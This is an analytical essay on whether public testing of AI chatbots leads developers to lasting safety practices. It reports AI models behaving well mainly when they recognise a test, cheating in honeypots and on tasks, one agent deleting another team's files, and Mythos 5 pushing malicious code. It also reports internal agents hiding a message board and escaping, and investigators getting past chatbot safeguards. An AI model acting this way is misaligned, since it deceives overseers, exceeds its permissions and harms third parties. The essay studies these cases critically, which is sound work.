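Kai scores each possible answer separately, so reversing the order of the options can't change its decision on any question. This is a general fix for one kind of sensitivity to wording, but Kelling concedes that the order of the sentences describing the situation can still matter. Hanzo also offers a policy layer, a set of fixed rules that can make the model's decision stricter but never looser. The rules apply only to decisions that a customer's software has declared in advance.

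It is unclear how much of Kai's performance came from the model. Kelling writes that the benchmark measures the model alone, but elsewhere he writes that he tested Kai with the policy layer in charge. If a rule against causing extra deaths settled the answers, good results would show that the rule works on trolley problems but would reveal little about Kai. Such a rule could apply well beyond trolley problems, but it can only compare the deaths included in its input, and the model still has to read the situation and work out who would be hurt.

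Kelling also ran a variant test on a competitor, Claude Opus 5.5, which never pulled the lever when doing nothing was safer. When Hanzo moved the dilemmas to power grids, hospitals and chemical plants, the model chose a destructive action in 15.1% of setups where doing nothing would have harmed no one. A narrow fix would produce this pattern, and Kelling concludes that training has only taught models the approved answers to textbook dilemmas.

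The new scenarios may just be harder, though, and some of the scoring is debatable. In 258 of 301 cases, Claude saved people from immediate danger by sacrificing equipment such as a hospital's backup oxygen supply, a power substation or a reactor's coolant pumps. Kelling counts this as a failure, but whether it was one depends on how likely losing the equipment was to kill other people, and how many. Hanzo also wrote these scenarios, decided what counted as an error and sells the product that the post recommends. A more convincing check would test both models on scenarios that outsiders wrote after Hanzo had settled on a version of Kai.

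### When a model recognises the test

A variant test can also give a misleadingly good result if the model detects that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Developers now measure this ability, known as evaluation awareness, and report it in system cards.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to investigate simulated conversations, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's complaint is that the card gives little idea of whether awareness made the model behave better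 or worse, or by how much. Without that, readers can't tell how far to discount its good results.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model. The experiment put Claude models in a honeypot, a task designed to make cheating tempting. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when a sentence at the start of the prompt told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

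Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than earlier models across most of peralice's other honeypots. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. peralice calls the findings tentative after only a few days' work. If they hold up, the improvement in honesty was mostly limited to traps that the model could recognise.

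The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the same difficulty when it investigated a serious incident. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, and the model tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI then simulated the situation with several models.

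*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question, but it is still a reason for caution about popular tests that ask a chatbot what it would do. A developer could correct a model's stated answer to a famous dilemma without changing how the model acts when it has tools and a difficult task.

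Opus 5.5 was the exception and did not attack. The researchers think it may have behaved better than earlier Claude models partly because it suspected a test of its alignment. Its reasoning mentioned this suspicion more often, and such suspicions generally led models to hold back. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from this comparison because it was so aware of the simulation that they couldn't trust the results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the better behaviour of newer models.

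Models that believe they are being tested do not always behave well. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by reasoning, on poor evidence, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that some models say they are in a simulation when they are in real use. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model said the situation was not real.

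Ordinary users' prompts should be harder for a model to recognise as tests, because they arrive through the same app as everyone else's and often grow out of real tasks. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test. A message that is 20 times as common in tests as in normal use then has a 2% chance of coming from a tester, while one that is 100,000 times as common has a 99% chance. Few people need a picture of a pelican on a bicycle or advice about a runaway trolley, and models have probably seen both prompts discussed in their training text. An informal test may therefore be hardest to recognise when someone first finds a fault, and become easier to recognise as people repeat it.

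Nobody seems to have directly measured whether fixes reach beyond the prompt that went viral. Researchers could start by mixing real messages from Moore and colleagues' transcripts with Spiral-Bench's artificial ones and counting how often each model flags a message as a possible test. They could then add famous prompts and new variants of them, and see whether the models behave worse on the messages they flag less often.

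## Do public tests leave lasting safety practices behind?

A developer can fix a fault and still have no way to catch the next one. Defenders of public testing hope that after a failure the developer will also change how it works, for example by adding a test to its launch process. Such a practice is a safety norm if developers keep it up after public attention fades.

If a norm exists, a developer will run the test on every new model and publish the result even when it gets worse. A company that publishes results only when the scores are good is using the test for publicity. A developer that follows the norm will also let a bad result delay a launch, as OpenAI promised to do after withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

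It is harder to show that a public test caused the practice. At a minimum, the practice should have begun after the test and should address the fault it exposed. The best evidence would be a company's own statement, such as Microsoft's and IBM's references to *Gender Shades* when they updated their facial-analysis software. If developers that escaped criticism adopted the same practice at the same time, something else probably caused it.

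### From Gemini's pictures to bias evaluations

In February 2024, people shared pictures from Google's Gemini that gave historical figures an implausible race or sex. Google explained that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. According to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

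Seventeen months later, President Trump signed an executive order on ideological bias in the AI models that federal agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, gives three examples of such bias. In the first, "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order does not name the model, but TechRepublic links the example to Gemini and to an image tool from Meta. In the other two, a model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and one put avoiding "misgendering" ahead of stopping a nuclear apocalypse. All three are the kind of answer that people share as screenshots, and the order gives no figures for how common they were.

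The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can disclose any ideological judgments in a model by sharing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor has not complied, the vendor must pay for removing the model. This gave developers that sell to the government a commercial reason to have a bias evaluation they could show.

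OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests for political bias in autumn 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. In the worst case, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. If ChatGPT gives a billion responses a day, almost 100,000 of them could still be biased, so people looking for examples to screenshot could find them.

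Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used a system prompt to encourage even-handedness in its own models but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so the comparison may have been unfair to those two. Anthropic released the questions and grading instructions, so other people can repeat the test with different settings.

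The table shows how strong the evidence is for each link in the chain.

| Date | What happened | Evidence of a link to earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google paused Gemini's images of people | Strong: Google was responding to the shared pictures |
| February 2025 | Anthropic began reporting political bias for each new model | None stated |
| 15 July 2025 | OpenAI announced that it was developing new bias evaluations | OpenAI cited feedback from users and civil-society groups |
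| 23 July 2025 | Trump signed the order | Strong: the order describes pictures like Gemini's |
| 9 October 2025 | OpenAI published its evaluation | None stated |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic published its automated evaluation | None stated |
| 11 December 2025 | The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies | Certain: the order required the guidance |

The pictures clearly influenced the order, but we can only infer that the order influenced the evaluations. Neither company's account of its evaluation mentions the order or the 2024 pictures. The order cannot have started either effort, since Anthropic was already reporting political bias and OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) appeared eight days before Trump signed the order. The companies may have anticipated the order, and it may have affected how much they published and when. They may also have learned directly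 from Google's embarrassment. Anthropic had been training Claude on even-handed character traits since early 2024, around the time of the Gemini affair, but it does not say what prompted this.

The Gemini affair may have led to these evaluations, but they test for a related fault and would not have caught the original one. OpenAI tests only ChatGPT's written answers, and Anthropic's requests ask for text. A developer could do well on both and still release an image tool that draws Vikings of the wrong century, race or sex.

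### Whether the bias reports will last

The budget office's guidance gives vendors a reason to keep documenting bias. Agencies must get enough information from a vendor to decide whether its model complies, as the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the required documents include an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a fault. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027.

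These requirements are fairly weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) points out that vendors can evaluate themselves and that the guidance does not specify which assessments they must run. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the big developers already had contracts. Users must have a way to report biased answers, but the reports usually go to the vendor, which decides whether to act. Hickok runs an advocacy group that had pressed the government for stricter rules.

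The two evaluations date from late 2025, so they cannot show whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept reporting these measures throughout 2026. Anthropic had the longer record, covering every model since February 2025, while OpenAI promised only to share further results. xAI seems to have become less open about bias. It acknowledged political bias in its Grok 4 model card, but Hickok found in March 2026 that the Grok 4.1 card did not contain the word "bias".

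While the guidance is in force, a company that reports bias may only be trying to sell to the government. Continued reporting after December 2027, or reporting by developers with no government customers, would be better evidence of a norm.

### Grok's image editing

In early January 2026, users of the social network X showed that they could reply to a stranger's photograph and have Grok turn it into a sexualised image. Grok posted the results publicly, and the people pictured included women who had not consented and children. Every successful demonstration hurt someone, whereas most informal tests only show that a model could cause harm.

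xAI first limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, on 9 January. This reduced the number of people who could misuse them but left the fault in place for anyone who paid. About five days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The second change was closer to a real fix, although Reuters reporters found in the following weeks that Grok's chatbot would still sometimes make such images, even when they told it that the person had not agreed.

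Between the two announcements, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own later that month. The timing suggests that regulators sped up the second change, but public anger was growing over the same few days, so the regulators' effect is hard to separate from the effect of the publicity.

The US government, an important customer, did not drop Grok. Hickok says a coalition that included her group warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its conspiratorial claims about South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll. Agencies could still buy Grok for 42 cents each under an 18-month contract signed in September 2025, and it remained on a Defense Department platform with more than three million users. A White House official had told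 senators that the penalties for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found no sign that anyone had applied them to xAI.

Developers probably respond differently because the same failure does more damage to some of them than to others. xAI has marketed Grok as an "anti-woke" model, so complaints that it says offensive things may drive away few customers and even attract some. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and presents itself as careful, so a similar complaint would hurt it more. xAI did change its product within two weeks over sexualised pictures of children, which are illegal in many countries. But it reported less than before on political bias, where the only likely penalty was losing contracts that nobody threatened to cancel.

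Developers do not seem to share a norm even on a danger that everyone recognises. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested how chatbots responded to users who seemed to be planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases, while Meta AI helped in 97% of responses and Perplexity in all. The press had covered such cases for years, and the developers had all seen the same coverage.

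### Gray Swan's tracker

A standing rating could make it harder for a developer to ignore a fault after news coverage ends. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 17 benchmarks, including tests of how well models resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and has a separate report for each of 78 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, notes that the tracker also tests for ideological bias, so outsiders may be able to follow this bias even if developers stop reporting it.

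The most widely noticed result was how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

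| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be luck, but the order at the top may not mean much. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs, and a single case of cheating would produce a score of 0.8%. Sol's 1.1% is not a multiple of that, so there must have been more runs, but Astra and Sol could still differ by only a few cases of cheating. A rating also has to apply to a model rather than a company, since two versions of Google's Gemini 4 released within a week of each other scored 8.0% and 18.6%.

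Minor cheating matters partly because it may be a sign of worse behaviour. Cawley (2026) quotes this argument in his headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA adds that Anthropic research in August found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. However, a low score for cheating could also mean that a model recognised the test, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulation.

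Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. This makes the tests harder to game, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are fair. The company also sells AI security services, so alarming results could bring it customers, and the developers it rates could become customers too. A security company may lose business if AI models become safe, whereas the insurers behind IIHS gain when cars become safer. Gray Swan's list of changes includes a result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that the company is rating at least one model with its own brand. It publishes an independence policy and invites people to report errors.

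Other organisations could check Gray Swan's findings. UK AISI, for example, has an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions and flags cheating in AISI's own evaluations. AISI treats the resulting figures as minimum estimates because the monitor can miss cases. If two organisations with different interests found that the same models cheat most, buyers would have more reason to believe both.

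The tracker also gives informal testers a permanent role. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions in which people try to bypass models' safeguards, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. It uses the successful attacks in its benchmarks. In the November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models succeeded. At that rate, someone making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

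### A nutrition label for chatbots

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 809 measures of how a chatbot affects the person using it, such as whether it encourages emotional dependence or does a student's thinking for them. The researchers ran six simulated conversations per measure with each of ten models, or 48,540 in all. A one-page "AI Nutrition Label" summarises each model's results for parents, teachers and other non-experts.

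The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. Such encouragement is a good candidate for a standing rating, because a user who enjoys the conversation has little reason to post it as a failure.

As with other AI ratings, nobody has linked ImpactBench's scores to what later happens to users. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that their results describe models in particular settings rather than finished products. Google's charity, Google.org, supports the project. The group also reports that its earlier research on AI companions was cited as a key inspiration for a California law, Senate Bill 243. A law can keep a practice going after the public has lost interest, so influencing legislation may create lasting norms more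 reliably than public embarrassment of developers.

### The GAO test

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of a covert test. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced feasible information that could help someone plan an attack. The information was not new, but each chatbot assembled it in less than 12 hours, work that might otherwise have taken weeks or months. Safeguards reacted in every case, but the investigators got past them.

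Claude was much more likely than its rivals to discourage violence in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests, but determined investigators still got dangerous help from it. A developer's model can therefore do well on the requests that most testers try and still give dangerous help to someone who persists.

GAO labelled the chatbots A to D without naming them. It also assigned each one at random to one of two kinds of attack, so readers could not have compared all four fairly even with the names. Hiding the names may have been sensible, since a malicious reader could use them to choose a chatbot for a particular purpose. But it also means that no developer gains or loses customers because of how long its chatbot resisted.

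Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The public cannot use GAO's results to check that promise because people don't know which result belongs to which company. GAO could check it by repeating the test and telling Congress whether the safeguards had become harder to get past. The test created some political pressure. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported new calls for congressional oversight on the day of its release.

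### Protecting testers and handling their reports

Some of the chatbots' safeguards suspended accounts in response to GAO's tests. A government agency can cope with this, but a hobbyist who finds a serious fault may lose access to the product and be accused of breaking its terms of use. Cautious testers then avoid dangerous subjects, so the public mostly learns the results of harmless tests, such as those involving pelicans and car washes.

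*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed remedies based on long-standing practice in software security. Developers would promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow set rules. Testers would report faults on a standard form so that staff could reproduce them, and a shared centre would pass each report to every developer it might affect. The centre is needed because a trick that works on one chatbot often works on others. A tester who tells only one company leaves its rivals' users exposed, while posting the trick online reveals it to criminals and developers at the same time.

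A protection of this kind could also give criminals an excuse, since anyone caught seeking dangerous information could claim to be testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes to protect only testers who follow established good practice, and to keep everyone liable for real harm. The proposals would also make norms easier to observe. A company with a reporting scheme could publish how many reports it received and how long it took to handle them, and outsiders could see whether it kept this up in quiet years.

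### The proposal for audits

Even with better protection, testers would still lack access to anything the developer keeps private. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts examine a developer's confidential information, including its training process, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff. The audits would cover models the developer uses internally as well as those it sells.

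The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level. Brundage and colleagues want every leading developer to reach the first level now and the most advanced ones to reach the second soon.

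An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major update. This would stop people relying on outdated results and turn a single inspection into a continuing practice. Auditors would choose their own measures rather than check the ones the company preferred. The budget office's guidance on bias does not require auditors to choose their own measures.

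Companies might shop around for a lenient auditor, especially if they pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a non-profit body to supervise auditors under government-approved standards. Some co-authors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Outside access does not guarantee much scrutiny either. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will provide meaningful oversight.

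### What the public cannot test

Users can test only the models that developers release, so prompting ChatGPT could not have revealed what OpenAI's internal agents did. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* describes how the agents set up a secret message board in May and June 2026, swapped ideas for cheating on a cybersecurity test, and eventually reached the internet. OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice. They cleaned up the system, but the agents got out again two days later. The company learned of the second escape only when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that unknown agents had hacked it.

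Private access can also change an expert's opinion. In October 2026 the independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models had limited abilities, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the report's public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

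The gap between public and internal models may be growing. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. Public pressure could make that option more attractive, since customers can't post embarrassing screenshots of a model they never use. But Anthropic pointed out in its response that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

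Rare failures are difficult to test for, even in a released model. If a tester runs a prompt n times and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean runs therefore rule out only rates above roughly one in 3,300. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would still happen 1,000 times a day in a product with a billion daily conversations. Users would run into these failures but would not necessarily report them. They have good reason to post a silly answer, but not to reveal that the model gave them real help with a crime.

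Defenders of public testing reply that visible failures make people demand oversight of what they cannot see. The GAO test partly supports this, because it prompted calls for Congress to act even though it used publicly available products. But the strongest reaction of 2026 followed the disclosures about hidden models. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it might have broken the law, and members of both parties called for new scrutiny. OpenAI delayed its Astra model, and Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests. The public may have taken the disclosures more seriously because it had already seen chatbots fail, but there is no direct evidence of this.

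Public demand can also produce oversight that the public cannot follow or that targets the wrong fault. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI that summer but decided not to release it. The 2025 order on political bias addressed a fault that millions of people had seen in pictures, and did not cover internal models. It did establish that agencies can demand evidence about a model before buying it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to use the same power to require audits, which would give developers a reason to open their unreleased models to inspection long before the public could test them.
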